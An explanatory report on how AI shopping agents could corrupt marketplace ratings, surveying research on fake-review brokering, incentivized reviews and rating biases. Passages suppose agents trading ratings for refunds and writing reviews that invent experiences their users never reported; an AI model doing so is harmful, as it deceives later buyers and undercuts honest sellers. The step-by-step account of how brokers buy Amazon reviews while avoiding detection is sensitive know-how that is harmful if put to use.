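# How AI shopping agents could corrupt online ratings and reviews

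## What do ratings do for a market, and where do shopping agents come in?

Online marketplaces such as Amazon, eBay, Airbnb and China's Taobao bring together buyers and sellers who have never met and may never deal with each other again. Nearly all of these marketplaces ask customers to rate what they bought, combine the ratings and show the result to later customers. A market's reputation system is the set of rules by which it collects, combines and shows ratings and reviews. AI systems now shop for people in some of these marketplaces, and they could weaken reputation systems by bargaining with ratings and by producing reviews in bulk.

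### Hidden quality and the two jobs of a rating

The owner of a used laptop knows whether the battery is failing, but the buyer does not. Suppose half the laptops for sale are sound and half are faulty. A sound one is worth $400 to a buyer, and its owner will not sell for less than $300. A faulty one is worth $100 to a buyer, and its owner would take $50. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $250. At that price the owners of sound laptops keep them, so only faulty ones remain for sale, and buyers who work this out offer no more than $100. No sound laptops are sold, even though each sale would have left both buyer and seller better off. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of failure in 1970 in "The Market for 'Lemons'", whose title uses the American slang for cars with hidden faults.

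Sellers can also hide what they do. An Airbnb host may skimp on cleaning, for instance, and the next guest finds out only on arrival. The economist Tadelis illustrates both problems with a simple game in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. A buyer values an item at $25 and the price is $15. Shipping costs the seller $5, and the seller has no other use for the item, so an honest sale leaves each side $10 better off. But the buyer pays first, and a dishonest seller makes more by keeping the $15 and sending nothing. If a share *p* of sellers is honest, a buyer who trades once can expect to gain 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) dollars. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.6, so a careful buyer would stay out of a market where 55% of sellers are honest.

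If the seller trades again a month later with the first month's conduct on record, a dishonest seller who cheats at once makes $15 and loses the next sale. One who ships the first item makes $10 and can still cheat the next month for $15, which is worth 15δ today, where δ (between 0 and 1) measures how much a trader cares about next month's money. Shipping first pays better if δ is above one third. Even a buyer who expects every dishonest seller to cheat at the first chance will now take the risk when *p* exceeds 15/(25 + 10δ), because a good first trade reveals a seller worth returning to. For a very patient buyer, that threshold is 3/7, or about 43% honest sellers, down from 60% with a single trade.

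The second buyer can be a different person from the first, as long as the record is public. A rating therefore informs the next buyer, who can avoid a cheat, and disciplines the seller, who ships the item because a bad record would reduce future sales. The discipline depends on the information, because a seller who expects the record to stay clean whatever happens has no reason to spend the $5.

### The life of a review

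eBay's system, which Tadelis describes in detail, is a good guide to how a purchase turns into a number. After the sale the buyer has sixty days to leave positive, neutral or negative feedback, with a comment. Many never do. About 65% of eBay's buyers left feedback in 2016, down from more than 80% in the site's early years. Since 2008 eBay's sellers have been able to leave buyers only positive feedback or none, while on Airbnb hosts and guests still review each other. What the review is about also varies. Amazon's best-known reviews judge the product, which tells a buyer little about the seller who ships it.

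Large platforms screen reviews for breaches of their rules before displaying them, and remove some. They then calculate summary scores from the ratings. A laptop seller in Tadelis's example had a feedback score of 21,814, the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones. The seller's page also showed 99.2% positive feedback, the share of positives among all positive and negative ratings from the past twelve months.

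Neutral ratings and silence count in neither figure. At 99.2%, eight of every thousand counted ratings are negative. If half of those eight buyers had left no rating, the page would have shown about 99.6%, and no later reader could have told the difference. Taobao's rule favors positive ratings even more. When a seller there rates a buyer positively and the buyer leaves no rating, the platform automatically enters a positive one, so talking a buyer out of a complaint can produce a positive rating.

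Many other sites use one to five stars and show an average. Platforms also use ratings to decide which offers to list first and which sellers get a badge, such as eBay's "Top Rated Plus", so a small change in a score can affect how many people see an offer. A buyer, or increasingly a buyer's AI agent, then reads the score and perhaps a few comments before deciding whether to buy.

### What shopping agents can do in late 2026

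A shopping agent is an AI system that a buyer authorises to search, buy, complain or bargain on their behalf. The most prominent is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on September 8, 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT, xAI's Grok and the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can also shop.

Many shoppers already use AI to search and compare products, but few let it place orders. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose, while agents placed about one order in 6,150. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded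 $20 million in agents' orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about one dollar for every $2,000 of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe handled over the same days a year earlier.

Growth from that base is very fast. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that orders completed by agents in its clients' stores ran at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Muse, which was less than three months old, placed 53% of agent orders in the last week of November, ahead of Grok with 19% and ChatGPT with 18%. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 for purchases people made directly. Forter sells services to stores that deal with agents, and its figures cover only its own clients, but such rapid growth from a tiny base is roughly consistent with the small shares that Manic and Stripe give.

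Agents are also still unreliable buyers. Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, fifteen trips each. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

The evidence on complaints and bargaining comes mostly from Meta's advertising for its AI agent, Muse. Muse can call customer service for its user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), and an agent that can do that can ask for a refund. Meta also says Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta's examples include selling a car and lowering a bill, and Revell's *Meta introduces Muse, a personal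 AI agent* (2026) lists both among the product's features. None of this shows how often people use Muse to haggle or how good its results are.

It is technically possible for an agent to post a review under its user's account. Review boxes are web forms, and most agents that buy things now do so by filling in web forms. Forter found that 80% of agents' orders in the week of November 23 went through the store's ordinary pages, where the agent browses, clicks and types much as a person would, compared with 15% in the week of September 7. The rest went through commerce protocols, in which the store gives the agent a checkout directly. An agent limited to such a checkout has no obvious way to reach the review form, but one that uses the store's pages while its user is logged in probably does. Its review could carry the "verified purchase" mark, which means that the reviewing account bought the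 product through the platform.

Meta's main safeguard covers spending. The user must approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the store and saving a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Approval at the checkout would not catch a star rating or a sentence about ratings in a complaint, because neither costs money.

Sellers are getting agents too. A seller agent is an AI system that lists or prices goods, bargains, or handles complaints for a seller. At the end of September, Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced a version of Muse for small businesses that works in the background on the owner's goals. Once buyers and sellers both have agents, a dispute over a late parcel could go from complaint to settlement without a person reading it.

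### Which stores let agents in

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) shows that retailers disagree about how much access to give outside agents. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases. Tapestry, which owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Target sells through ChatGPT, and the travel site Expedia has joined Muse, according to Le Recul's *Meta Muse* (2026).

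Amazon, the large exception, blocks outside agents while it builds its own. On September 20 it shut out Meta's Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It plans to do the same to Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon's choice is especially important because so many purchases are made there. PYMNTS found that consumers completed 59.7% of their most recent AI-assisted purchases on Amazon's own website.

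In March 2026 Amazon won an injunction that kept Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon accounts, but a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw it out on August 4. The judges reasoned that the assistant is a tool and its user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, so the federal and Californian hacking laws Amazon had invoked did not apply to Perplexity. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

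It is unclear how far that reasoning extends. The judges relied on the fact that Perplexity's assistant works inside a browser on the shopper's own machine, but Muse runs on a separate virtual machine. The case also concerned access to a website, and responsibility for a review that an agent posts there is a separate legal question.

### Why delegation matters

Buyers find out whether a product is any good only after they have paid for it, so nearly all the value of an honest review goes to strangers. Economists call this kind of thing a public good because anyone can use it, one reader's use takes nothing away from another's, and the writer cannot charge for it. Self-interested people supply too little of a public good. Tadelis makes this point about eBay, where leaving feedback takes time and a selfish buyer would not bother. Most buyers left feedback anyway, which suggests that gratitude,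 annoyance and a sense of fair play also motivate people. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, said he built the site on the premise that people are basically good.

A shopping agent works for one buyer. If its instructions are to get that buyer the best price or the largest refund, the welfare of later customers is not part of the task unless the developer or the user includes it. This can matter even when the agent is well made and not malicious. A person with a broken kettle might write an angry review without thinking of it as something to bargain with, but an agent looking for leverage to get a refund could well find the review before anything else.

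Delegation could also improve ratings. People who leave no feedback stay silent largely because writing it takes effort, and an agent removes most of that effort. It has the order date, the delivery date and the record of any return, so it could ask its user a single question a week after the parcel arrives and post the answer. If many users allowed that, ratings might start to include the third of eBay's buyers who now leave no feedback, and would represent customers better. Whether delegation helps or harms ratings depends largely on the instructions agents receive and on what platforms allow.

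One route to corruption is the rating trade, in which a buyer gives, raises, withholds or removes a rating in return for a concession. A concession is anything of value that a seller gives up in a bargain or dispute, such as a refund, a discount or an upgrade. Both parties can gain from the deal. In Tadelis's game, a seller who has just cheated stands to lose a second sale worth $15, so it would gladly pay the first buyer a few dollars to keep its record clean. The next buyer bears the loss and has no say. People can already make such deals, and some go as far as review blackmail, in which they post or threaten a bad review and demand payment to withdraw it. But haggling is tedious and a little embarrassing, and it is rarely worth an evening over a $15 item. An agent can haggle without taking up the buyer's time, so it can propose a rating trade in every dispute, and a seller's agent can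 settle thousands of disputes on the same terms.

Agents could also corrupt ratings by mass-producing fake reviews, which misrepresent who wrote them, or whether and how the writer experienced the product. Language models have made the text nearly free, and agents could supply much of what else makes reviews look like they come from ordinary customers, by running accounts, placing real orders, and spreading the postings over weeks. Sellers have an obvious reason to use such agents, either to raise their own scores or to lower a rival's. A milder version of the problem can arise without anyone intending fraud. An agent set to review everything its user buys may have a record of when a pair of shoes arrived and what they cost, but not of how they feel to wear. If it writes that they are comfortable without asking the user, it has invented an experience, and a few million users with the same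 setting would fill a marketplace with such reviews.

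## How much damage do fake reviews already do?

Sellers were buying fake reviews in bulk well before language models could write them. On Amazon, they usually get a real customer to order the product, receive it and post a false opinion. Researchers have infiltrated this trade and tracked the products in it, producing fairly good estimates of how it affects sales, prices and shoppers.

### How a seller buys five stars

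Oak and Shafiq (2021) give the most detailed account in *The Fault in the Stars*. They posed as shoppers in Facebook groups where sellers look for reviewers, and eight brokers sent them spreadsheets listing about 1,600 Amazon products. They also surveyed 38 brokers and 36 buyers who write the reviews.

The brokers lived in Pakistan and Bangladesh and worked for sellers in China. The buyers lived in the United States, Britain and Canada. A broker posts a photo of a product, such as a vacuum cleaner, in a Facebook group with the brand name blurred. An interested buyer finds it on Amazon by searching for ordinary keywords, since Amazon might notice a direct link, and pays the full price. The buyer sends a screenshot of the order to the broker, who passes it to the seller. Ten to fifteen days after the parcel arrives, the buyer posts a five-star review, ideally with photos, and sends a second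 screenshot once the review is live. The seller waits for this screenshot before refunding the price, usually through PayPal, and paying the broker.

Brokers earn $4 or $5 per review. One in Bangladesh made almost $250 in a good month, compared with about $100 from a regular job. Most buyers get only the free product, though some resell it, and one made more than $300 that way in a month. Few buyers seem to need the money, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and the lowest income among them was $25,000 a year.

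These are incentivized reviews, because the buyer receives something of value for writing them. They are also fake, because the seller pays only for five stars, whatever the buyer thinks of the product. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023) reports that the buyer often doesn't open the box.

The trade in fake reviews also hurts sellers who take no part in it. Eleven of the buyers in Oak and Shafiq's survey had left negative reviews on products they had bought normally, even good ones, because a profile full of five-star reviews looks suspicious.

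The participants cheat each other too. Some buyers collect the seller's refund and then return the product to Amazon for a second one. Fifteen of the brokers had seen this happen. Some brokers give the seller their own PayPal details instead of the buyer's and keep the refund. Some sellers pose as a rival, recruit buyers for the rival's product and never pay them. The buyers think the rival has swindled them, so they return the product and post angry reviews. Four buyers and five brokers said they had experienced this.

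Despite all this, the trade still seems to be large. Gandhi and Hollenbeck counted 23 active Facebook groups in an average week, with about 16,000 members each and 568 sellers' posts per group per day. By their crude calculation, that could mean 4.5 million products a year, but this is better read as an upper limit because it comes close to counting every post as a new product. As far as outsiders could see, Amazon's response was weak. Over six weeks, it removed only 20 of the 1,600 products Oak and Shafiq studied.

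Facebook later took down most of the groups that Oak and Shafiq had found, but the trade survived. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes much the same business in October 2026, with Facebook still an important channel. The business now also serves firms that want better ratings on Google Maps, reportedly including Canadian professional practices. Some operators use both paid reviewers and AI. In September 2026, Singapore's competition commission accused one provider of selling fake reviews to about 100 businesses (AsiaOne, *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers*, 2026). The provider allegedly used AI-generated text and reviewers recruited through Telegram, and offered a dashboard for clients to manage their ratings.

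### What a fake review costs

Gandhi and Hollenbeck calculate what one fake review costs the seller of a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the buyer $25 plus about $1.64 in sales tax, and PayPal charges about 73 cents. Amazon passes on $23 of the original payment after taking an 8% commission. The seller loses $4.37 in cash plus the $15 product, or about $19.40. A broker's fee brings the total to roughly $24.

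An ordinary sale of the same product earns the seller $8, so the fake review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales, or about three with the broker's fee. A better-made product that also sells for $25 but costs $20 to make earns only $3 a sale after other costs, so its seller would need about eight extra sales to cover the review and the fee. When two products sell at the same price, the seller of the one that costs less to make has more reason to buy fake reviews.

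Most of the cost of a fake review is the product itself, so AI that only writes the review saves the seller little. Agents that run the buying accounts could save much more. If a seller's own agents placed the orders and the seller took the parcels back to resell, each review would cost less than $4 in tax and commission, plus shipping. This is an inference, and it assumes that Amazon would not notice.

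The same arithmetic explains why Amazon's sellers mostly praise their own products and rarely attack each other's. To post a one-star review as a verified buyer, a seller has to pay full price for the rival's product, and many of the customers the rival loses will go to other sellers.

Fake reviews cost less to post where reviewers don't have to buy anything. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier's *Promotional Reviews* (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it. Independent hotels, which had the most to gain from faking, had more positive reviews on TripAdvisor relative to Expedia than chain hotels did. Hotels next door to independent hotels had relatively more negative reviews on TripAdvisor. Luca and Zervas's *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016) found a similar pattern among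 restaurants on Yelp. Suspicious praise was more common for restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones, and suspicious criticism was more common for those facing more competition.

Luca and Zervas treated the reviews that Yelp's own filter had set aside, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fakes. Any such filter catches some honest reviews and misses some fake ones, so the true share of fakes could be higher or lower. The hotel study's evidence is also indirect. The gaps between the two sites appear where the incentives to cheat are strongest.

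### What happens to products that buy reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) gives more direct evidence, because the researchers could see sellers recruiting reviewers. Research assistants watched the Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020 and identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were asking for five-star reviews. The researchers then tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales before, during and after each campaign.

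Ratings, reviews and sales all rose as soon as a campaign began and fell as soon as it stopped. This alone doesn't prove that the fake reviews attracted customers, because the paid buyers' own orders count as sales and a seller who is buying reviews may also be advertising more. To isolate the effect, the researchers used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy that altered how much manipulation was possible, for reasons unrelated to any one seller's plans. They found that rating manipulation had a large causal effect on sales.

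After the fake-review campaigns ended, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, especially for new products. Hollenbeck and his colleagues conclude that mostly low-quality products buy fake reviews. He calls the one-star reviews "something like a backlash" in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*. Some of these reviews may reflect disappointment more than quality, since a customer who was promised a five-star kettle will probably judge a mediocre one more harshly than a customer who expected little. But customers would not leave so many one-star reviews if the products were good.

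### What shoppers lose

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment in which people chose between products. The researchers randomly varied whether and how fake reviews appeared. Fake reviews made people more likely to choose worse products, with an estimated loss of about 12 cents for every dollar spent. The effect was larger for frequent online shoppers and smaller for people who already distrusted reviews.

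Teaching people about fake reviews cut the loss by 44%, to about 7 cents. But Osborne says awareness campaigns do little good. Both could be true if a lesson helps in an experiment, where people choose soon afterward, but its effect fades by the time they shop for themselves.

Another reason for doubt is that shoppers can barely tell which products have fake reviews. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, showed 401 people ten Amazon product pages each and asked how likely it was that each product had bought reviews. The average answer was 42% for products that had bought them and 39% for products that hadn't. In a second survey, people who looked at the reviews did no better, with average answers of 35.2% for products that had bought reviews and 34.8% for products that hadn't.

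Participants earned more for answers closer to the truth, but the payment rule was flawed. An answer of *x*% paid *x* cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − *x* cents if it hadn't. Anyone who thought fraud more likely than not could therefore expect to earn the most by answering 100%, and anyone who thought it less likely than not could do so by answering 0%. The exact percentages may therefore not match what participants believed, but the flaw doesn't explain why the two kinds of product got nearly the same answers.

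*AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* finds that AI summaries give fake reviews extra prominence, which improves the sales ranks of manipulated products.

### Nine good reviews out of ten

Fake reviews can harm a market in two ways, which Gandhi and colleagues call misinformation and mistrust. Misinformation means buyers believe inflated ratings and choose the wrong product. Mistrust means buyers know some ratings are false but not which ones, so they discount even honest ones.

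A simple example shows both. Suppose half the products in a category are good and get 90% positive reviews, while the other half are bad and get 50%. A shopper sees a product with nine positive reviews and one negative. About 387 of every 1,000 good products with ten reviews would have exactly that record (10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.387), compared with only about 10 of every 1,000 bad ones (10 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0098). The chance that the product is good is therefore 387 out of 397, or 97.5%.

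Now suppose that 40% of each bad product's reviews are fake and positive. The other 60% are honest, and half of those are positive, so the chance that a review is positive is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. About 121 of the 1,000 bad products now have nine positive reviews out of ten (10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 = 0.121). The chance that a product with this record is good falls to 387/(387 + 121), or about 76%.

A shopper who doesn't know about the fakes still believes that a product with this record has a 97.5% chance of being good. That shopper is misinformed, expecting one such product in forty to be bad when almost one in four is. A shopper who knows about the fakes correctly puts the chance at 76%, but applies that figure to every product with the same record, so an honest seller of a good product loses more than 20 percentage points of trust because of what other sellers did. If the platform then deleted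 every fake without anyone noticing, the misinformation would be gone, but the second shopper's mistrust would remain, because they would still put the chance at 76% when it was really 97.5%.

The example's assumption that 40% of reviews are fake is somewhat worse than the average for Amazon products with bought reviews, but not extreme. When Gandhi and colleagues asked people what share of a product's reviews were fake if its seller was known to buy them, the average guess was 38%. The researchers themselves estimate that fakes make up an average of 47% of such products' five-star reviews. In the example, fakes make up 57% of the positive reviews.

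Lost trust could eventually drive good sellers out. Suppose good sellers offer the sound $400 laptops from the earlier example and bad sellers offer the faulty $100 ones. A buyer who is 97.5% sure the seller is good would pay up to about $390, and one who is 76% sure would pay about $330. Below 67%, the buyer would offer less than the $300 that owners of sound laptops want, and those laptops would leave the market. If slightly more than half of bad sellers' reviews were fake, a buyer would be less than 67% sure of a seller with nine positive reviews out of ten.

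### Measuring the two harms on Amazon

Gandhi and colleagues estimated both effects for real products. They collected prices, ratings and sales for the roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were seen buying reviews on Facebook, and for their close competitors. To judge which reviews were fake, they looked for people who had left five-star reviews on several of the products whose sellers bought reviews. They then estimated how strongly shoppers respond to price and to the quality they infer from ratings, and simulated the market with and without fake reviews.

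Buying fake reviews raised a product's rating by an average of 0.7 stars. An estimated 41% of honest reviewers would have a five-star experience with a product that had fake reviews, compared with 64% for one that didn't.

The table below shows the simulated effects after sellers adjust their prices, as changes from a market where no reviews are fake and shoppers fully trust them. Buyers' welfare is the value they get from their purchases beyond what they pay. The sales and revenue changes are calculated from the simulated totals in the 2024 draft.

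| Simulated market | Buyers' welfare | Unit sales, products that buy fakes | Unit sales, honest products | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, trusting shoppers (misinformation only) | −0.79% | +27.6% | −2.6% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, wary shoppers (mistrust only) | +0.15% | −3.0% | −1.5% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews, wary shoppers (both) | −0.68% | +25.4% | −4.1% | −1.0% |

Misinformation does nearly all the damage to buyers. Mistrust alone leads to many mistakes, but they are small because a wary shopper usually ends up with a product almost as good as the best choice. Mistrust also pushes sellers to cut prices, since a good rating sets a product apart less clearly. The lower prices slightly outweigh the mistakes in the 2024 draft, but only largely offset them in the newer version (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025).

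Fake reviews and mistrust both hurt honest sellers. With both present, the price of the typical honest product falls by 6 cents and it still sells less, while the price of the typical product with fake reviews rises by 23 cents. The revised study gives similar results. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that sellers who buy fake reviews gain 27.2% in unit sales and honest sellers lose 4.4%.

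The 2024 draft estimates a small loss per buyer, 24 cents in one place and 15 cents in another, for products with a median price of about $24. That is 1% or less, while Akesson and colleagues found a loss of 12%. The two figures measure different things. Akesson's experiment showed shoppers manipulated products at fixed prices, while the draft's simulation averages over everyone in the market, including the many who buy honest products and now pay a little less for them.

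The simulation probably understates the long-run harm. Prices, search positions and new reviews can change in it, but the products on sale and their quality stay the same. Good sellers can't leave the market or lower their quality, so the simulation can't capture the laptop owners' response, which is the main reason to worry about mistrust. Its data also come mostly from 2019 and 2020, before anyone could generate reviews cheaply with AI.

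### Does Amazon have a reason to stop it?

The evidence on whether Amazon gains from fake reviews is mixed. According to the text of the 2024 draft, Amazon earns slightly more with fake reviews than without them, but in the draft's simulated totals it earns 1% less. The 2025 version concludes, consistent with those totals, that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform.

Both versions still find a problem with Amazon's incentives. Amazon takes a share of sales, so it gains when shoppers overrate products and loses when they distrust ratings. The simulations suggest its revenue would be highest if fake reviews were common and everyone believed them. Quietly deleting fakes is the worst policy for revenue in the short run, because sales of the manipulated products fall while shoppers remain just as suspicious. Amazon would earn more by advertising strict enforcement and removing only enough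 fakes to make the claim believable.

Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, according to Osborne. It has made no finding against the company. In March 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal rejected the Bureau's request for Amazon's transaction data, which might have helped answer the question. The court held that the Bureau had not justified such a broad request, according to Mach (2026) in *FCA rejects Competition Commissioner’s data request amid alleged Amazon ‘fake reviews’ investigation*.

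### Could fake reviews leave ratings informative?

Some economists argue that manipulation need not destroy the information in ratings, most famously in Dellarocas's *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (2006). Suppose a batch of fake reviews raises any product's rating by 0.2 stars. Going from 3.5 to 3.7 stars might bring a bad product five extra sales a week, while going from 4.5 to 4.7 might bring a good one fifty, because it moves up to the first page of search results. The seller of the good product can then afford more fake reviews than the seller of the bad one. All the ratings are inflated, but the gap between good and bad products grows, so a high rating becomes a better sign of quality.

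This result depends on demand being convex in the rating, meaning that each further step up brings more new sales than the last. Gandhi and colleagues think this is plausible on Amazon, because ratings affect search results. Yet they find that sellers there buy reviews mostly for worse products, so something else must outweigh the effect of convex demand.

One possible reason is that bad products cost less to make, so their sellers recover the price of a fake review sooner. Another is that bad products' ratings have more room to rise. If 40% of a product's reviews are fake positives, a bad product in the example above goes from 50% positive to 70%, but a good one goes only from 90% to 94%. Gandhi and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation. Most of the products whose sellers bought reviews would recover the cost of one within a few quarters, but only about half of the products whose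 sellers hadn't bought reviews would recover it within two years.

Dellarocas's result is therefore most likely to hold where good and bad products cost about the same to make, the top few positions get most of the sales, and bad sellers expect to stay in the market long enough for the backlash to hurt them. Even then, good sellers would be paying about $20 a review to show buyers that their products are good, which honest ratings used to do for free.

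Glazer, Herrera and Perry give a different reason for optimism in *Fake Persuasion*. In their model, fake reviews can push public opinion the way the faker wants, but readers still learn from the reviews as long as some are honest.

In the worked example, shoppers still learn from reviews, but slowly. A shopper who knows about the fakes needs a little over 30 reviews, 90% of them positive, to be as confident as ten honest reviews would have made them. This is a serious delay on Amazon, where half of the products in Gandhi and colleagues' wider sample had 51 reviews or fewer.

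Shoppers can also completely stop learning from reviews when only bad sellers cheat. If 80% of a bad product's reviews are fake, 90% of its reviews are positive (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9), the same share as for a good product. Shoppers then can't tell which product is good, no matter how many reviews they read.

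## How do payment and fear of retaliation bias real customers' reviews?

Ratings would be inaccurate even without fake reviews, because many real customers never write a review, and their experiences differ from those of customers who do. Payment can also change what customers write, as can the fear that a seller will respond to a bad review by giving the customer one. Economists have measured these biases, mostly on Airbnb, eBay and Taobao.

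### The customers who stay silent

Suppose a seller satisfies 80% of its customers. If 40% of the satisfied customers leave a rating but only 20% of the dissatisfied ones do, then every 1,000 customers produce 320 positive ratings and 40 negative ones, and the seller's page shows 89% positive. With the same response rates, a seller that satisfies only half of its customers would show 67%. Buyers can still tell which seller is better, but the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 22. If the worse seller's dissatisfied customers are less likely to leave ratings than the better seller's, the worse seller can show the higher percentage.

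From April 2014 to May 2016, Airbnb tested whether offering coupons would get more guests to leave reviews. The experiment covered about 655,000 homes that had been booked but had no reviews yet. If a guest had not left a review eight or nine days after checkout, Airbnb sent a reminder email. For a random half of the homes, the email also offered a $25 coupon for a review, regardless of the rating. Fradkin and Holtz, who both worked for Airbnb during part of the research, analyzed the results in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (2022).

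The coupon raised the share of these guests who left a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. The drop is small because the average includes reviews that guests would have written anyway. If the coupon did not change what those guests wrote, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars. Only 49% of the extra reviews gave five stars, compared with 63% of reviews in the group without coupons. Another 47% gave three or four stars, compared with 34% in the other group, while one-star reviews were equally rare in both, at under 2%. Many of the guests who reviewed only because of the coupon had apparently had decent but imperfect stays, and without their reviews a home looks slightly better than it is.

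Paying for reviews also skews who writes them. Reviewed trips cost about $34 less on average in the coupon group than in the other group, where they averaged $639, probably because $25 matters more to a traveler on a budget. The worst experiences still went underreported, because even among guests offered the coupon, those who had complained to Airbnb during their stay were less likely to write a review than those who had not.

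### More reviews, but no better matches

Later guests did not benefit from the extra reviews. In the 120 days after the stay, homes in the coupon group received about 1% more bookings than the others, but the stays were shorter, so the homes did not sell more nights or earn measurably more. Guests who stayed at these homes over the following year later booked 1% to 1.6% fewer nights on Airbnb than guests at the other homes, depending on how the researchers adjusted for differences between guests. Fradkin and Holtz take this as a sign that the guests were less satisfied, and therefore that the program had matched some of them with worse homes.

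This is surprising, since the extra reviews were more critical on average. Fradkin and Holtz suggest that star ratings became less informative because some guests with mediocre stays wrote a review for the coupon and gave five stars anyway. When a home's first review was a five-star one, the next guest's rating was about 0.02 stars lower in the coupon group than in the other group. The coupon prompted only about 29% of its group's five-star reviews, so if those reviews caused the whole gap, each one overstated quality by roughly 0.07 stars. That is still small, and the researchers warn that comparing only homes with reviews can mislead, because the homes may differ in other ways.

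Conditions on Airbnb also limited how much an extra review could help. Homes without a coupon soon got reviews from other guests, and the median home in the coupon group received its first review only six days sooner. Airbnb hid the average star rating until a home had three ratings and rounded it to the nearest half star, so a single four-star rating rarely changed what anyone saw. An extra review would probably matter more for an obscure product that sells a few times a year. The experiment still shows that a platform can collect 53% more reviews from a group of customers without helping later customers choose.

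### A dollar for feedback on eBay

In the Airbnb experiment, the platform paid for reviews, which mainly changed who wrote them. When the seller pays, a customer may also feel obliged to be kind. Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, tested this by selling identical USB memory sticks on eBay from two accounts they set up. In some listings they offered a $1 or $2 rebate for leaving feedback, a large sum for an item that sold for $3.82 on average. They asked for "honest feedback" in those listings, and the rebate did not depend on the rating. They also varied the quality of the service, shipping some orders at once and others two weeks late.

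Buyers who got their order promptly left only positive feedback, with or without a rebate. The rebate did make them more likely to leave some, with 76% doing so when the seller offered nothing, 79% for $1 and 93% for $2. The late orders gave buyers something to complain about, with these results:

| Rebate offered | Buyers with late orders | Left positive feedback | Left neutral or negative feedback | Left none |
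|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7 (35%) | 5 (25%) | 8 (40%) |
| $1 | 16 | 9 (56%) | 3 (19%) | 4 (25%) |
| $2 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 1 (7%) | 4 (27%) |

The share of all buyers who complained fell from 25% to 7% with the $2 rebate. That share would not have changed if the rebate had only drawn extra reviews from satisfied buyers. The rebate therefore seems to have led some unhappy buyers to stay quiet or leave praise, even though a complaint would have earned them the same $2.

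However, the numbers are very small. The 35 buyers offered either nothing or $2 made six complaints. If the rebate made no difference, the $2 group would get one or none of those complaints by chance about 17% of the time. The groups also bought at different times, and some bought from different accounts. Cabral and Li's published version (2015) reports that a rebate significantly reduced negative feedback after slow shipping, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

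In the first weeks of Cabral and Li's experiment, their research assistant mistakenly paid the $1 rebates before buyers had left any feedback, so a buyer could keep the money and write nothing. Even so, 48 of 60 buyers left feedback, all of it positive. The figures were exactly the same in the next phase, when the rebate came only after the feedback. Buyers also bid no more for memory sticks that came with a rebate, although a buyer who planned to leave feedback anyway should have treated the rebate as a discount. Perhaps they did not notice the offer or did not believe it. In the 2015 version of the paper, Cabral and Li prefer the other explanation, that buyers were returning a favor and did not think of the rebate as payment for a service.

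### Paying for any review and paying for praise

Taobao turned the same idea into an official feature in March 2012, a few months after Li had proposed it to the research arm of Alibaba, Taobao's parent company. A seller could offer a reward for feedback, in cash or as a store coupon, and Taobao froze the money in advance. Software judged each comment by its length, its content and whether it mentioned the product's main features. If the comment was informative enough, Taobao paid the buyer from the seller's deposit, whether the comment was favorable or not. The median cash reward was only one yuan, or about 16 US cents.

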